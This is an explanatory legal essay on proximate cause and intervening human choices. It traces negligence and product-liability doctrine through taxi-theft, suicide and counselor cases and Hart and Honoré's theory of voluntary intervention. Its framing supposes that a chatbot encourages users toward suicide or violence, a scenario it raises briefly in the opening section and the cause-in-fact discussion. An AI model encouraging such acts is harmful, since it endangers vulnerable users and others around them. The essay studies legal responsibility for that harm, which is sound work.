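# Proximate Cause and Intervening Human Choices in Harm Influenced by AI

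## How negligence law connects an act to a harm

Proximate cause limits which consequences of an act the actor is legally responsible for. Courts argue about it most when another person's decision comes between the act and the harm. For example, if a chatbot encourages a user, the user decides to kill himself or attack someone else, and someone dies, the question is whether the user's decision relieves the company that built the chatbot of liability.

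Families have raised this question in a series of American lawsuits, most of them under negligence and product liability, two branches of tort law (the law that lets injured people sue for compensation). In *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, a 2026 post for a Minnesota law journal, Ayanian expected causation to decide the negligence claims. The rules on causation come from cases about simpler things, such as stolen cars, where they are easier to follow.

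### The elements of negligence

To win a negligence claim, an injured person must prove five elements. She must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm certain people in certain ways, and that he breached it. She must also show that the breach was both a cause in fact and a proximate cause of the harm, and that she suffered actual damage. Some courts count four elements because they treat the two kinds of cause as a single element.

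All five appear in the Connecticut Supreme Court's *Snell v. Norwalk Yellow Cab, Inc.* (2019). In December 2009, a taxi driver parked at a housing complex in a high-crime part of Norwalk and went inside, leaving the cab unlocked with the key in the ignition. Two teenagers who had been drinking and smoking marijuana meant to steal from the cab, but saw the key and took the cab for a joyride. The teenager driving nodded off in traffic in Stamford and ran into the car ahead. Trying to get away, he drove over the curb, hit a fire hydrant and then hit a woman named Brenda Snell, whose medical costs had reached millions of dollars by the time of trial.

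Snell sued the driver and the cab company. By the time the case reached the state's highest court, the defendants disputed only proximate cause, meaning whether the driver was legally responsible for what two thieves did with his cab. They did not dispute that he owed Snell a duty, that he had breached it, or that she was badly hurt. They also accepted cause in fact, since without the key there would have been no theft.

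### Cause in fact

The usual test for cause in fact is the but-for test, under which the defendant's conduct is a cause of the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Taken alone, the test excludes very little. The Connecticut judges, quoting a treatise, remark that no crime or injury would ever have occurred but for the creation of the world.

The but-for test also fails when two causes operate at once and either would have been enough to cause the harm. Suppose two people each light a fire, and the fires merge and burn down a house that either fire alone would have destroyed. Each person can truthfully say that the house would have burned anyway. Courts do not let both escape liability. They ask instead whether each person's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm.

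The Supreme Court of California made that exception the state's general test in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991). A twelve-year-old who could not swim had gone to a lake with a friend's family. The friend, who was fourteen and twice his weight, pushed him out over deep water on a paddleboard and admitted rocking it before it tipped. The younger boy drowned. The jury found the friend and both his parents negligent, but found that their negligence had not caused the death.

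The trial judge had given the jurors a definition of "proximate cause" that included the but-for test. The Supreme Court concluded that the word "proximate" had probably led them to focus on the nearest cause, the boy's inability to swim. It cited an experiment in which 23% of lay subjects misunderstood the term, some of whom heard it as "approximate cause". The court disapproved the instruction and preferred the substantial-factor wording. It reasoned that this wording "subsumes" the but-for test, because conduct that made no difference to the outcome cannot have been a substantial factor in it.

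Justice Kennard dissented. She argued that the old instruction had covered both whether the conduct contributed to the death and whether justice required holding the defendants responsible for it, while the majority's new wording covered only contribution. She was right that the second question had been left out. The phrase "substantial factor" has caused trouble ever since, because California courts use it for cause in fact while Connecticut courts use it for proximate cause.

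California's current standard jury instruction on causation, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), defines a substantial factor as anything that reasonable people would regard as having contributed to the harm, so long as it was more than remote or trivial. It need not be the only cause. An optional last sentence adds the but-for test, and judges omit it where two independent causes would each have been enough to produce the harm. The commentary quotes a decision stating that "a very minor force that does cause harm" is a substantial factor. It also explains that the claimant must prove causation is more likely than not, so even odds are not enough.

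When someone dies by suicide after conversations with a chatbot, the developer does not win on cause in fact merely by showing that illness or grief contributed far more than the chatbot did. But the family must ordinarily persuade a jury that the person would probably have lived without the chatbot's replies, and there is no way to test that directly.

### Intervening acts and superseding causes

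The theft of the taxi was an intervening act because it came after the driver's carelessness and helped to produce the injury. A superseding cause is an intervening act that relieves the earlier actor of liability. The Connecticut Supreme Court concedes that judges have often used the terms interchangeably. This hides the question in dispute. Everyone agreed that the teenagers intervened, but the defendants had to establish that the intervention relieved them of liability.

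The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, publishes summaries of the common law known as Restatements, which courts are free to adopt or ignore. In one of its illustrations, someone negligently leaves a hole in a sidewalk. That person is liable if a passer-by carelessly bumps a pedestrian into the hole, but not if the passer-by pushes the pedestrian in on purpose, even though the injuries are identical.

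Courts need a way to distinguish the careless bump from the deliberate push. For suicide, they long had the suicide rule, which made suicide a superseding cause as a matter of law, with some exceptions. For other acts they have needed a general test, and the Institute has published two.

Section 442 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965) lists six considerations without weighting them. The table applies them to the taxi.

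| Consideration in section 442 | The stolen taxi |
|---|---|
| (a) The later force brings about a different kind of harm from the one that the negligence would otherwise have caused | No. A bad driver in a stolen car hurt a bystander |
| (b) In hindsight, its operation or its consequences look extraordinary | Arguable. Fleeing a collision along the sidewalk is unusual, even for a thief |
| (c) It operates independently of the situation that the negligence created, or is not a normal result of it | Mixed. The theft depended on the key; the flight was the thieves' own decision |
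| (d) It comes from a third person's act or failure to act | Yes |
| (e) That act wrongs the victim and makes the third person liable to her | Yes |
| (f) How culpable the third person was | Very. The teenager at the wheel pleaded guilty to larceny and first-degree assault, among other crimes |

A judge could use such a list to reach either result. In *Humble Oil & Refining Company v. Whitten* (1968), a Supreme Court of Texas case, Humble had delivered a sixteen-foot storage tank to a drilling site with no ladder and no gauge, so workers had to climb up to check the level. One of the drilling contractor's workers built a wooden ladder, tied rope to the top and left the other end loose on the tank because he found nothing to fasten it to. A few days later another worker, John Whitten, shone a lantern at the ladder, thought the rope was secure, climbed up and fell. The jury found for Whitten.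 The court assumed that Humble had been negligent and could have foreseen that someone would build a ladder, but it threw out the verdict. It held that considerations (c), (d) and (e) required that result because the loose rope had created a new and hidden danger.

The Restatement (Third) replaces the list with one test. Its section 29 limits liability to "harms that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious", and section 34 applies the same limit where an independent act or a force of nature also helped to cause the harm. To apply this scope-of-risk test, one identifies the risks that made the conduct careless, then considers whether the harm resulted from one of them. In the drafters' illustration, which the Supreme Court of Iowa repeats in *Thompson v. Kaczinski* (2009), a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it on her foot and breaks a toe. The hunter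 is not liable for the broken toe, because the risk that made his act careless was that she would shoot someone.

In the taxi case, leaving the key in a cab in a high-crime area is careless because someone may steal the cab, drive it badly and hurt a bystander. Snell was injured in this way, so under section 34 the driver can be liable despite the theft. A court that emphasized considerations (d), (e) and (f) could relieve him of liability on the same facts. The tests also give different results in the oil tank case, where the missing ladder is dangerous because workers will improvise one and fall.

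The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because other parts of the Restatement (Second) agree with section 34. Under section 449, even a crime does not relieve the defendant of liability if the likelihood of that crime is what made him negligent. The scope-of-risk test also has a weakness, because its result depends on how broadly one describes the risk. The risk that a thief will drive badly includes what happened to Snell, but perhaps no one foresaw that a thief would mount the sidewalk to escape from a collision.

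The jurors in her case found that the theft and an accident were foreseeable and that the driver's negligence was a proximate cause of her injuries, but they also found that the accident was outside the scope of the risk. The Connecticut Supreme Court held that these answers contradicted each other and ordered a new trial. In an easier case from 1987, a Connecticut appeals court refused to extend liability for leaving a car unlocked to an assault by a thief who had driven the car away, parked it, and then attacked someone while robbing a store.

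Goldberg and Zipursky (2009), in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, object to section 34 as a whole. They imagine a car that stalls on a railroad crossing because of a manufacturing defect. In one version the engineer of an oncoming train deliberately runs it down, and in another a sinkhole swallows it. Under section 34, the carmaker is not liable in either version because nobody could have foreseen the event. The rule gives no separate weight to the fact that the engineer committed murder. Goldberg and Zipursky reply that courts do treat another person's wrong as special, and that the drafters were recommending a rule while claiming to describe one. They argue that the new scheme, applied literally, could make a person who cosigns a friend's car loan liable to the victims of that friend's road rage. The Illinois Supreme Court had rejected a similar claim against a cosigner in 1995.

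Their criticism is persuasive as an account of what courts had been doing, but it has not stopped courts from changing course. Iowa adopted section 29 in the same year, and the Connecticut judges noted that their recent decisions lean toward section 34, though they kept superseding cause for some cases. A company's potential liability for a user's act therefore depends partly on which state's law applies.

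### Strict product liability

Negligence depends on how the defendant behaved, while strict product liability depends on the product he sold. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability*, a claimant can prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would have expected when someone used or misused it in a foreseeable way. A product that meets those expectations can still be defective if, on balance, its design is not as safe as it should be. When the Supreme Court of California set out both standards in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), it told juries to focus on "the product, not on the manufacturer's conduct". A claimant may also sue the same company for careless design, but under the Judicial Council's *CACI No. 1220. Negligence*, she has to prove that the company was careless.

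Strict liability does not require carelessness, but the defect must still have been a substantial factor in the harm. In a case against General Motors, the California court held that a defect in the car did not cause the claimant's broken ankles if the crash was violent enough to break them whatever the car's design. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability*, a user's misuse defeats the claim entirely only if it was unforeseeable and the sole cause of the injury; otherwise jurors may weigh it when they divide the fault. Whether a chatbot is a "product" at all is a separate dispute, and Ayanian notes that courts have usually treated software as a service.

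### Comparative fault, and who decides

Dividing fault between the parties is a fairly recent practice. Under the older doctrine of contributory negligence, a claimant whose carelessness had contributed to the injury recovered nothing. Under comparative fault, jurors assign each party a percentage of the fault. If they value the harm at $1 million and put 40% of the fault on the claimant, she recovers $600,000. California extends comparative fault to strict liability. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1207A. Strict Liability* (2024) provides for reducing the damages of a claimant who was herself negligent.

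The change removed much of the reason for the superseding cause doctrine. Before 1986, a Connecticut defendant who bore a small part of the blame could be liable for the whole injury, with no right to recover a share from the others. Finding a superseding cause spared him. Once the legislature let juries divide damages among careless defendants, the state's highest court abolished the doctrine for later acts of mere negligence. The doctrine still applied in Snell's case because the teenagers had been reckless. The statute forbids dividing damages between negligent and reckless parties, so the taxi driver would owe either all of the damages or none.

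The same reasoning applies to deliberate acts. A court has less reason to reject a whole claim because of a suicide or a killing when jurors can assign that act a percentage of the responsibility than when they cannot.

The outcome also depends heavily on who applies the tests and when. A company sued by a family will usually begin with a motion to dismiss (in California courts, a demurrer), which asks the court to end the case on the pleadings, taking the alleged facts as true. The Utah Supreme Court (1982) upheld the dismissal of a suit over a car stolen with the keys in it, reasoning in a few paragraphs that the thief's driving is an independent cause in "all but the most unusual circumstances". Courts in Illinois, Nebraska and Pennsylvania rejected such suits because they found that the owner owed no duty, while courts in Georgia, Minnesota and Ohio did so because they found that the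 theft broke the causal chain. Snell's claim involved much the same carelessness, but it went to a jury.

Iowa has moved more of the decision to jurors. In *Thompson*, a storm blew part of a dismantled trampoline from a yard onto a road, and a driver swerved and crashed. The trial judge ended the case before trial, reasoning that nobody could have foreseen the crash. The Supreme Court of Iowa reversed. It held that judges decide on policy grounds whether whole classes of defendants owe a duty, without considering what was foreseeable in the particular case, which is a question for the jury. A judge who considers the scope of the risk before trial must identify all the harms that could have made the conduct careless, and may end the case only if no reasonable jury could find the claimant's injury among them.

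California's rule is broadly similar. The Judicial Council of California notes that proximate cause is ordinarily a question of fact, but a judge may decide it from the complaint alone if the only reasonable conclusion is that causation is absent. A dismissal at that stage usually comes before a family has seen the company's internal records. A refusal to dismiss means only that the claim could succeed if the allegations are true. The family still has to prove that the chatbot caused the harm.

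## Suicide as a break in the causal chain, 1881 to 1988

Courts that applied the suicide rule to negligent defendants usually began with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Scheffer v. Railroad Company* (1881).

On December 7, 1874, two trains collided in Virginia, injuring the head, neck and spine of Charles Scheffer, a passenger in a sleeping car. According to his executors' complaint, the injuries brought on an incurable brain disease, with "phantasms, illusions, and forebodings of unendurable evils". Eight months after the collision he killed himself, leaving a wife and children. The trial court ended the case on a demurrer, before hearing any evidence, and the Supreme Court affirmed.

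Justice Miller gave two reasons. First, Scheffer's own act was "a new cause, and a sufficient cause of death", and tracing the death past that act to the collision would allow tracing it all the way back to the first cause of everything. Second, the suicide was not "the natural and probable consequence" of the collision, and the railroad's employees could not have foreseen either the suicide or Scheffer's insanity.

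Miller combined these reasons, but they lead to different rules. If a suicide is always a new cause, no family can ever recover, but if the reason for denying recovery is that nobody could have foreseen the suicide, the result should change when somebody could have. Judges also often leave questions of foreseeability to jurors. In one of the precedents that Miller relied on, sparks from a steamboat had set fire to an elevator and then to a sawmill and lumber yard several hundred feet away. The Supreme Court had approved of letting the jury decide whether the second fire was to be expected, whereas Scheffer's executors never reached a jury.

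### Delirium, frenzy and uncontrollable impulse

The executors had alleged that Scheffer's illness "prostrated all his reasoning powers", and they still lost. State courts softened the rule a little, as shown by the decisions quoted in the Washington Supreme Court's *Arsnow v. Red Top Cab Co* (1930). In the most influential of these, from 1903, the Massachusetts court said it would hold a railroad liable for a suicide that resulted from an "uncontrollable impulse", or that the injured person carried out in delirium or frenzy without any conscious purpose to die. But a "moderately intelligent power of choice" was enough to break the causal chain, even if a disordered mind had determined the choice. The judges said the subject brought them close to the problem of free will and predestination, which they declined to pursue too far.

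In May 1927 a taxi hit Harvey Arsnow in Seattle. His wife, Ella, testified that afterwards he could spend three or four hours on an errand half a block away and come home unable to say where he had been. He sued the cab company, the jury could not agree, and three days after the trial he killed himself. Ella Arsnow took over the suit. Two doctors who had known her husband testified that he had been insane. A second jury believed them and awarded her $5,000 for his suffering and $15,000 for his death.

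Arsnow's widow lost both sums. The court accepted that he had been insane but found no evidence of frenzy or an uncontrollable impulse. He had often told her that he would kill himself, and had told his doctor that he feared something would drive him to it. She offered these statements as evidence of an irresistible impulse, but the judges thought they showed that his mind was still working and that he had used "both reason and knowledge gained by experience". The finding also ended the claim for his suffering, because under Washington law at the time an injured person's own suit survived his death only if the injury had caused it.

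The judges admitted that the rule "may seem harsh", but they worried about where liability would stop. If the cab company had to pay for Arsnow's suicide, it might also have to pay if he had killed somebody else or run somebody over while driving. The worry is reasonable, but it does not explain where they drew the line, because the court was prepared to hold a defendant liable for a suicide in delirium, and a man in delirium can also kill a stranger.

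In an earlier life insurance case, the same court had approved a more generous jury instruction, which allowed the family to recover if the dead man had been too ill to understand the moral character and the consequences of his act. The *Arsnow* judges distinguished that case because it involved a contract for which the insurer had been paid.

### The old law of self-murder

These opinions barely explain why an insane man's choice should spare the person who made him insane from liability. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), the California Court of Appeal offered a historical explanation. Suicide was a felony at common law, and the court quoted William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, who described it as an offense against both God and the king. The law punished it with burial in the highway and forfeiture of the dead man's goods, a penalty that fell on his family. Anyone who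 persuaded another to kill himself was guilty of murder.

The California judges believed Blackstone's view was the "unspoken major premise" of the older decisions against families. Suicide had never been a crime in California, so they felt free to reconsider those decisions.

An unspoken premise is hard to prove, and the opinions in *Scheffer* and *Arsnow* discuss causation and foresight, not sin or crime. The wording of later rules gives the theory some support. Blackstone wrote that even a lunatic who killed himself in a "lucid interval" was a felon, and in 1934 the American Law Institute used the same phrase to mark where a negligent defendant's liability ended.

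The Massachusetts test fits the theory less well. Blackstone excused people who could not tell right from wrong, but the Massachusetts judges relieved the railroad of liability even if the dead man's insanity had left him "free from moral responsibility". Someone who had committed no crime under the old law could still break the causal chain. The judges seem to have cared more about whether he had chosen to kill himself than about whether he was to blame for it.

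Contributory negligence also made it harder for families to recover. Statutes generally allowed a family to sue over a death only if the dead person could have sued had he lived. An Indiana court applied this rule to a worker who had killed himself after an injury in a nail factory, reasoning that his family could recover only if he could have sued for a self-inflicted injury. Since even a victim's momentary carelessness was a complete defense, courts could hardly treat his deliberate act as a weaker one. Comparative fault later removed this difficulty.

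### Illness that the defendant caused

The American Law Institute put the insanity exception into section 455 of its first Restatement in 1934 and kept it in the Restatement (Second) of 1965. The section applies when a defendant's negligence has made someone delirious or insane. The defendant is then liable for the harm that this person does to himself if the illness

- (a) prevents him from realizing the nature of his act and the risk of harm in it, or
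- (b) makes it impossible for him to resist an impulse that the insanity has caused and that deprives him of the capacity to govern his conduct by reason.

According to the Institute's comments, clause (b) can cover someone who knows what he is doing, forms a purpose to die and chooses a means. It does not cover someone who has recurring attacks of melancholia because of the defendant's negligence and kills himself between attacks out of dread of the next one. This distinction is hard to defend. The dread results from the injury as much as the attacks do, but the family recovers nothing because he was thinking clearly when he acted.

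In *Orcutt v. Spokane County* (1961), the Washington Supreme Court quoted section 455 and applied the exception more generously than the *Arsnow* judges had. On a January night in 1956, a car fell into a washed-out stretch of county road. Marion Trickey, a passenger, suffered a concussion and several facial fractures. She attempted suicide repeatedly in 1957 and died by suicide that October. The trial judge dismissed the claim against the county after hearing her side's evidence.

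That evidence included testimony from a neuropsychiatrist who had examined Trickey twice. He thought the accident had very probably damaged her frontal lobes, and that this damage, together with her distress about her injuries, had produced an impulse she could not control. When asked whether she had known what she was doing, he answered, "yes, she did, but she couldn't resist it."

The court ordered a new trial by five votes to four. The majority approved of the rule in *Arsnow* but rejected applying it on the assumption that anyone who acted with knowledge and forethought must have been free to refrain. That assumption might have been proper where the family had only circumstantial evidence of an impulse, but Trickey's family had a doctor's opinion. In *Torts—Recovery for Suicide—Wrongful Death*, a note for a Washington law journal, Paul (1962) credited the decision with making recovery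 possible in the state when negligence led to suicide.

Justice Mallery, writing for the four dissenters, accused the majority of overruling *Arsnow* without admitting it. He argued that a person who uses a chosen means to reach a desired end is controlling her conduct, and that otherwise every unwise act would be uncontrollable. Chief Justice Finley, who voted with the majority, doubted that words such as "frenzy" and "controllable" had any precise meaning in medicine or law. He thought the county should challenge the doctor's opinion at trial, where it could call its own expert.

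Mallery was right that the two deaths were hard to tell apart. Both people had brain injuries, had given warnings, and knew what they were doing. The difference was that a doctor had testified that Trickey could not have stopped herself. The majority had made it easier for a family to reach a jury, but only if the family had an expert who would give similar testimony.

The difficulty is even clearer in *Fuller v. Preis*, which the New York Court of Appeals decided in 1974. Kenneth Lewis, a 43-year-old surgeon, hit his head in a car collision in December 1966, declined help and drove himself home. He had a seizure two days later and at least 38 over the next seven months, and had to give up surgery. His wife, who was partly paralyzed from polio, had nervous exhaustion, and in July 1967 he learned that his mother had cancer. He made a will that day. Two days later, after three more seizures,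 he killed himself. His wife had heard him say, "I must do it, I must do it."

Lewis left two notes. In one he wrote that he was "perfectly sane", and asked his family to keep the note secret because it could affect a legal case "worth a million dollars" to them. The defendants relied on that note, but Lewis's neurologist testified that the seizures had left him psychotic and unable to control his conduct. A jury awarded $200,000, but an intermediate appeals court threw out the claim.

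The Court of Appeals held that suicide is not a superseding cause as a matter of law, and that the evidence was strong enough for a jury. It reasoned that an irresistible impulse need not be sudden, so the impulse that led to Lewis's death could also have led him to prepare for it and write the notes. His belief in his own sanity did not settle the matter, since "most insane people are certain of their sanity". The judges were not persuaded that compensation would encourage suicide, and they did not think the risk of fraud or the difficulty of proof justified rejecting every claim. They ordered a new trial because the intermediate court had also found the verdict against the weight of the evidence.

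Signs of planning had defeated the claim in *Arsnow*, but a jury in *Fuller* could treat the planning as a symptom. If planning is consistent with both a free choice and an irresistible impulse, it cannot help a jury decide between them, and the verdict will depend heavily on which doctor the jurors believe. The New York judges called the concept of irresistible impulse "not entirely satisfactory". They suggested that a family should perhaps sometimes recover without proving one, provided the negligence had a significant causal connection to the death. However, the parties had tried the case under the old test, so the court left any change to a later case.

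### Deliberate cruelty

All these defendants had been careless, but some older courts had also applied the suicide rule to deliberate wrongdoing. The *Arsnow* judges quoted one such decision, in which a federal appeals court dismissed a widow's claim that the defendants had wrongfully arrested her husband and beaten him until he lost his mind and killed himself. The court reasoned that the defendants would not have been liable if he had escaped and killed the first man he met.

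*Tate* reached the opposite result. Justin Tate's widow and children alleged that the defendants had threatened and accused him in order to humiliate him in front of his friends, relatives and business associates, and that he had killed himself as a result. The California Court of Appeal rejected the defendants' argument that suicide always breaks the chain of causation. It held that a family has a claim if the defendant intended to cause serious mental distress or physical suffering and succeeded, and the resulting distress was a substantial factor in the suicide. The family need not prove insanity or an irresistible impulse, and it does not matter whether the defendant could have foreseen the death.

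The court based this result on the general law of intentional wrongs. Someone who intends to injure another person is liable for the kind of injury he intended, even if it happens in an extraordinary way or through someone else's crime. He also cannot use contributory negligence as a defense. The judges saw no reason to relieve such a defendant merely because his victim "knew what he was doing".

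The defendant must have intended to make the victim suffer, but need not have wanted the victim to die. The judges noted that California already made it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide, which showed that the law could hold one person responsible for another's decision to die. For defendants who were only negligent, the judges kept a version of the older test, which required the family to show that the dead person could not have decided against suicide.

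### Custody and known risk

A hospital that admits a suicidal patient has not made him ill and does not intend to hurt him, so neither exception applies to it. Yet in *Kent v. Whitaker* (1961), decided the same year as *Orcutt*, Washington's highest court found a hospital negligent without asking whether the patient had acted on an uncontrollable impulse. The hospital had admitted her because she had attempted suicide. It put her in a locked room, where staff could see her only through a peephole, and left her in the charge of a nurse who had at least twelve other patients. She killed herself while the nurse was with them. The court found that the hospital had failed in a specific duty to protect her against tendencies it knew about.

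The reasoning appears in full in the Washington Court of Appeals' *Hunt v. King County* (1971). In July 1967, Jerome Hunt, who was about twenty, arrived in restraints at a public hospital in Seattle, hallucinating and making threats. His father warned a doctor that he would "try every trick he could to get out", and the doctor promised to keep him locked up. The patients' rooms had window screens, but a utility room on the ward did not, so hospital rules required the staff to keep it locked. Three days after he arrived, Hunt found it unlocked. He was injured getting out, but he survived.

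The hospital argued that Hunt had caused his own injuries because he had acted voluntarily. The Washington Court of Appeals replied that this would "in the same breath both affirm and negate the duty". The hospital had a duty to protect Hunt from himself. If his self-harm relieved the hospital of liability, it would escape liability whenever the harm it was supposed to prevent occurred, and would have less reason to take precautions. Whether Hunt had acted voluntarily therefore did not matter, so long as the hospital could reasonably have foreseen what he did. Section 449 of the Restatement (Second) applies the same logic to crimes.

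The court distinguished *Arsnow* and *Orcutt* by the order of events. In those cases the claimants blamed an accident for the mental illness. Hunt was ill before the hospital did anything wrong, and it owed him protection because of his known illness. The judges did not decide whether a hospital must also guard against a risk that it has overlooked but could have discovered with reasonable care. In *Scott v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2026), the Washington Supreme Court drew on their reasoning when it rejected the automatic rule for claims against a seller.

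### The church counselors

A family can rely on *Hunt* only if the defendant had a duty to protect the person who died. That requirement was the obstacle in the California Supreme Court's *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). Kenneth Nally, who was 24, belonged to a Protestant church in Los Angeles with more than 10,000 members and had talked to several of its pastors about his depression. In March 1979 he attempted suicide. In the hospital he separately told two of the pastors that he was sorry he had not succeeded, and neither told anyone else.

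A psychiatrist at the hospital advised Nally to enter a psychiatric hospital, and so did a doctor one of the pastors had arranged for him to see. Nally refused, and his parents turned down the psychiatrist's offer to have him committed. He died by suicide on April 1. His parents sued the church and four pastors for negligence and for intentionally causing him distress.

The trial judge ended the case after the parents presented their evidence. An appeals court reversed, holding that counselors who are not therapists, whether religious or secular, have a duty to refer suicidal people to professionals. The California Supreme Court rejected that duty. Because a defendant who owes no duty cannot be negligent, whatever caused the death, the court did not need the suicide rule to decide the case.

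The majority began with the rule that nobody has a duty to protect another person from harm without a special relationship, such as a hospital's with its patient. Earlier California decisions had imposed a duty to prevent suicide on hospitals caring for suicidal patients, and had recognized malpractice claims against psychiatrists. The pastors were not giving Nally medical treatment and did not control his surroundings. They may have known that he was in danger, but the court held that knowledge or foreseeability alone does not create a duty. It also called the connection between the pastors' conduct and his death "tenuous at best", because five physicians and a psychiatrist had examined him in his last weeks.

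The majority also feared, as a matter of policy, that a duty to refer would discourage people from confiding in counselors, because doing so might get them committed, and that it could "stifle all gratuitous or religious counseling". The legislature had exempted clergy from the licensing rules for counselors and had protected volunteers who give first aid from ordinary negligence claims. Extending liability to "voluntary, noncommercial and noncustodial relationships" would conflict with the policy behind those laws. Judges would also have to set a standard of care for counselors of many different faiths, which the majority thought impractical and possibly unconstitutional.

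Justice Kaufman, joined by one colleague, agreed that the parents should lose but thought the pastors had owed Nally a duty. The church's training guide listed deep depression, suicide and schizophrenia among the problems its counselors could handle, and about half the people who came for counseling were not members. Kaufman argued that pastors who invited such people to rely on them had to recognize their limits and advise a suicidal person to see a doctor. These pastors had given Nally that advice several times, so they had not breached the duty.

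Kaufman's approach would have answered much of the majority's concern, since a counselor can tell someone to see a doctor without revealing confidences or having anyone committed. In a footnote, the majority declined to rule out liability for counselors who are not therapists but "hold themselves out as professionals". Kaufman said he was "baffled" that the majority could accept this and still find no duty, given how the church had described its services.

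The holding on duty concerned a failure to refer, not encouragement. Nally's parents also claimed that the pastors had encouraged him to believe he would still go to heaven if he killed himself. Their main evidence was a recording of a class one pastor taught about eighteen months after the death. The trial judge excluded it, and the California Supreme Court agreed that it did not tend to show anyone had encouraged Nally to die. The claim failed for lack of evidence. The court restated *Tate* without disapproving it, and said the intentional wrong included reckless disregard of the probability of causing distress.

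## Why a free choice was thought to end the first actor's responsibility

The judges in *Scheffer* and *Arsnow* assumed that only the person who commits a deliberate act is responsible for it. In *Causation in the Law* (1959, second edition 1985), the Oxford legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré tried to explain why people think so. They studied how people ordinarily talk about causes and argued that judges mostly reason in the same way.

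### The voluntary intervention principle

Suppose a camper carelessly leaves a fire smoldering, a breeze fans it, and the forest burns down. The forest would have survived without the breeze, but nobody thinks the breeze relieves the camper of responsibility. If a stranger had instead poured gasoline on the embers, most people would say the stranger burned the forest down. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare use a similar pair of cases to introduce the theory.

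Michael Moore, an American philosopher of law, sets out the theory in three steps in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, though he is one of its main critics. First, a cause must at least be a necessary condition of the harm, or a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for it. Second, most necessary conditions, such as the oxygen in the air, are only background, and only voluntary human acts and coincidences (abnormal conjunctions of natural events) count as causes. Third, such an act or coincidence is the cause of a harm only if no other voluntary act or coincidence comes between it and the harm. If one does, everything before it becomes background.

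Under the voluntary intervention principle, the part of the third step that concerns people, a free, informed and deliberate act by another person ends the causal chain. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on English criminal law, quotes in full the book's more cautious wording. In that wording, the second person must intend "to exploit the situation created by the first" without acting in concert with him, and his act only "normally" relieves the first person of responsibility.

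Honoré later defended the principle in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. He used the example of a student who could not have passed an exam without her parents, teachers, doctor and whoever paid the fees. If her success belonged equally to all of them, it would not be specially hers. Honoré thought people would lose part of their sense of identity if they had to share every success and failure in this way. Simester (2017), in *Causation in (Criminal) Law*, quotes a similar passage from the book, in which respect for persons depends on seeing ourselves as "separate authors of the changes we make in the world".

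This is a good reason to treat the exam result as the student's own, but it does not follow that her teacher deserves no credit. That conclusion requires the stronger claim that an act governed by one person's will cannot also be another person's doing. Glanville Williams, an English criminal lawyer, came close to making this claim in a 1989 article on *novus actus interveniens* (Latin for "new intervening act"). He accepted that choices have causes, which scientists study and judges may consider when passing sentence. But he argued that the law should trace responsibility back no further than a sane adult's will.

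### What makes an act voluntary

Almost everything people do on purpose is voluntary in a weak sense. The principle requires much more, and four kinds of condition can defeat it:

- **Ignorance.** A nurse who gives a patient medicine that someone else has secretly poisoned acts on purpose, but does not know what she is doing.
- **Pressure.** Moore's list of the conditions that courts apply excludes people who act because of threats, natural necessity or a legal duty. Williams also excluded anyone acting under stress that the defendant's conduct had produced.
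- **Immaturity.** A small child who plays with a gun that an adult has left out does not relieve the adult.
- **Mental disturbance.** The second person must be of sound mind, and Moore adds that he must not be very drunk.

These conditions are stricter than the test in the old suicide cases. Harvey Arsnow's widow lost because her husband had known what he was doing. But he was insane, so under the voluntary intervention principle that knowledge would not have been enough to end the first actor's responsibility. The principle therefore supports the suicide rule less than it first appears to.

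Courts have not applied the conditions consistently. In *Kennedy (No 2)*, an English case, an addict died after injecting himself with a drug that Kennedy had supplied. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that Kennedy had not caused the death, because the law treats informed adults of sound mind as "autonomous beings able to make their own decisions". Yet philosophers often use an addict reaching for his drug as an example of someone who is not free, as *Novus Actus and Beyond* points out. In *Blaue*, a stabbed woman refused a blood transfusion because of her religion and died. The court held her attacker responsible, although her refusal was considered and well informed. The difference may be that Blaue had forced his victim to decide about treatment, whereas Kennedy had put no pressure on the addict.

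*Wallace* is an even harder case. A woman threw acid over a former lover while he slept, intending to disfigure him so badly that nobody else would want him. He survived in constant pain and with worsening disabilities. After doctors ruled out any improvement, he asked for euthanasia in Belgium, his home country, where it is lawful. The doctors who assessed him found that he was of sound mind and that his request was voluntary and well considered, and they granted it. The attacker stood trial for murder in England. The trial judge thought there was no case to answer, but the Court of Appeal sent the charge to the jury, who had to decide whether it had been reasonably foreseeable that he would commit suicide because of his injuries. The jury did not find that she had caused his death, but convicted her of causing grievous bodily harm with intent. She received a life sentence with a minimum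 of twelve years.

*The Concept of Voluntariness* (Colburn, 2008) discusses a definition by the political philosopher Serena Olsaretti that separates voluntariness from freedom. Someone is free to do a thing if nothing prevents him from doing it. He does it non-voluntarily if he does it because he has no acceptable alternative, judged by an objective standard such as well-being. By this definition, the man in *Wallace* was free to ask for euthanasia but arguably did not ask voluntarily. The doctors had established that he could reason about his choice, but that does not mean he had an acceptable alternative.

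The definition works less well for a depressed person who wrongly believes that he has no way out. He has acceptable alternatives, so his suicide would count as voluntary under it. Hart and Honoré's conditions give a more plausible answer, because a disturbed mind or a serious mistake about one's situation can itself make an act less than fully voluntary.

### Reasons and opportunities

The voluntary intervention principle fits a stranger who takes advantage of a situation he happens to find, but not someone who acts because of what another person has told him. Hart and Honoré explained cases of the second kind separately. In these cases, the second person understands what the first has said or done, treats it as at least part of his reason for acting, and decides to act only afterwards. Unless the first person is merely giving advice, he also wants the second to act.

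When one person influences another in this way, the influence takes effect through the other's decision, so it would be odd to treat that decision as proof that the influence had ended. Under a similar limit in Moore's list of conditions, a later actor breaks the causal chain only if he acts "independently of any motive to so act supplied by the defendant".

How much responsibility remains with the first person depends on what he did.

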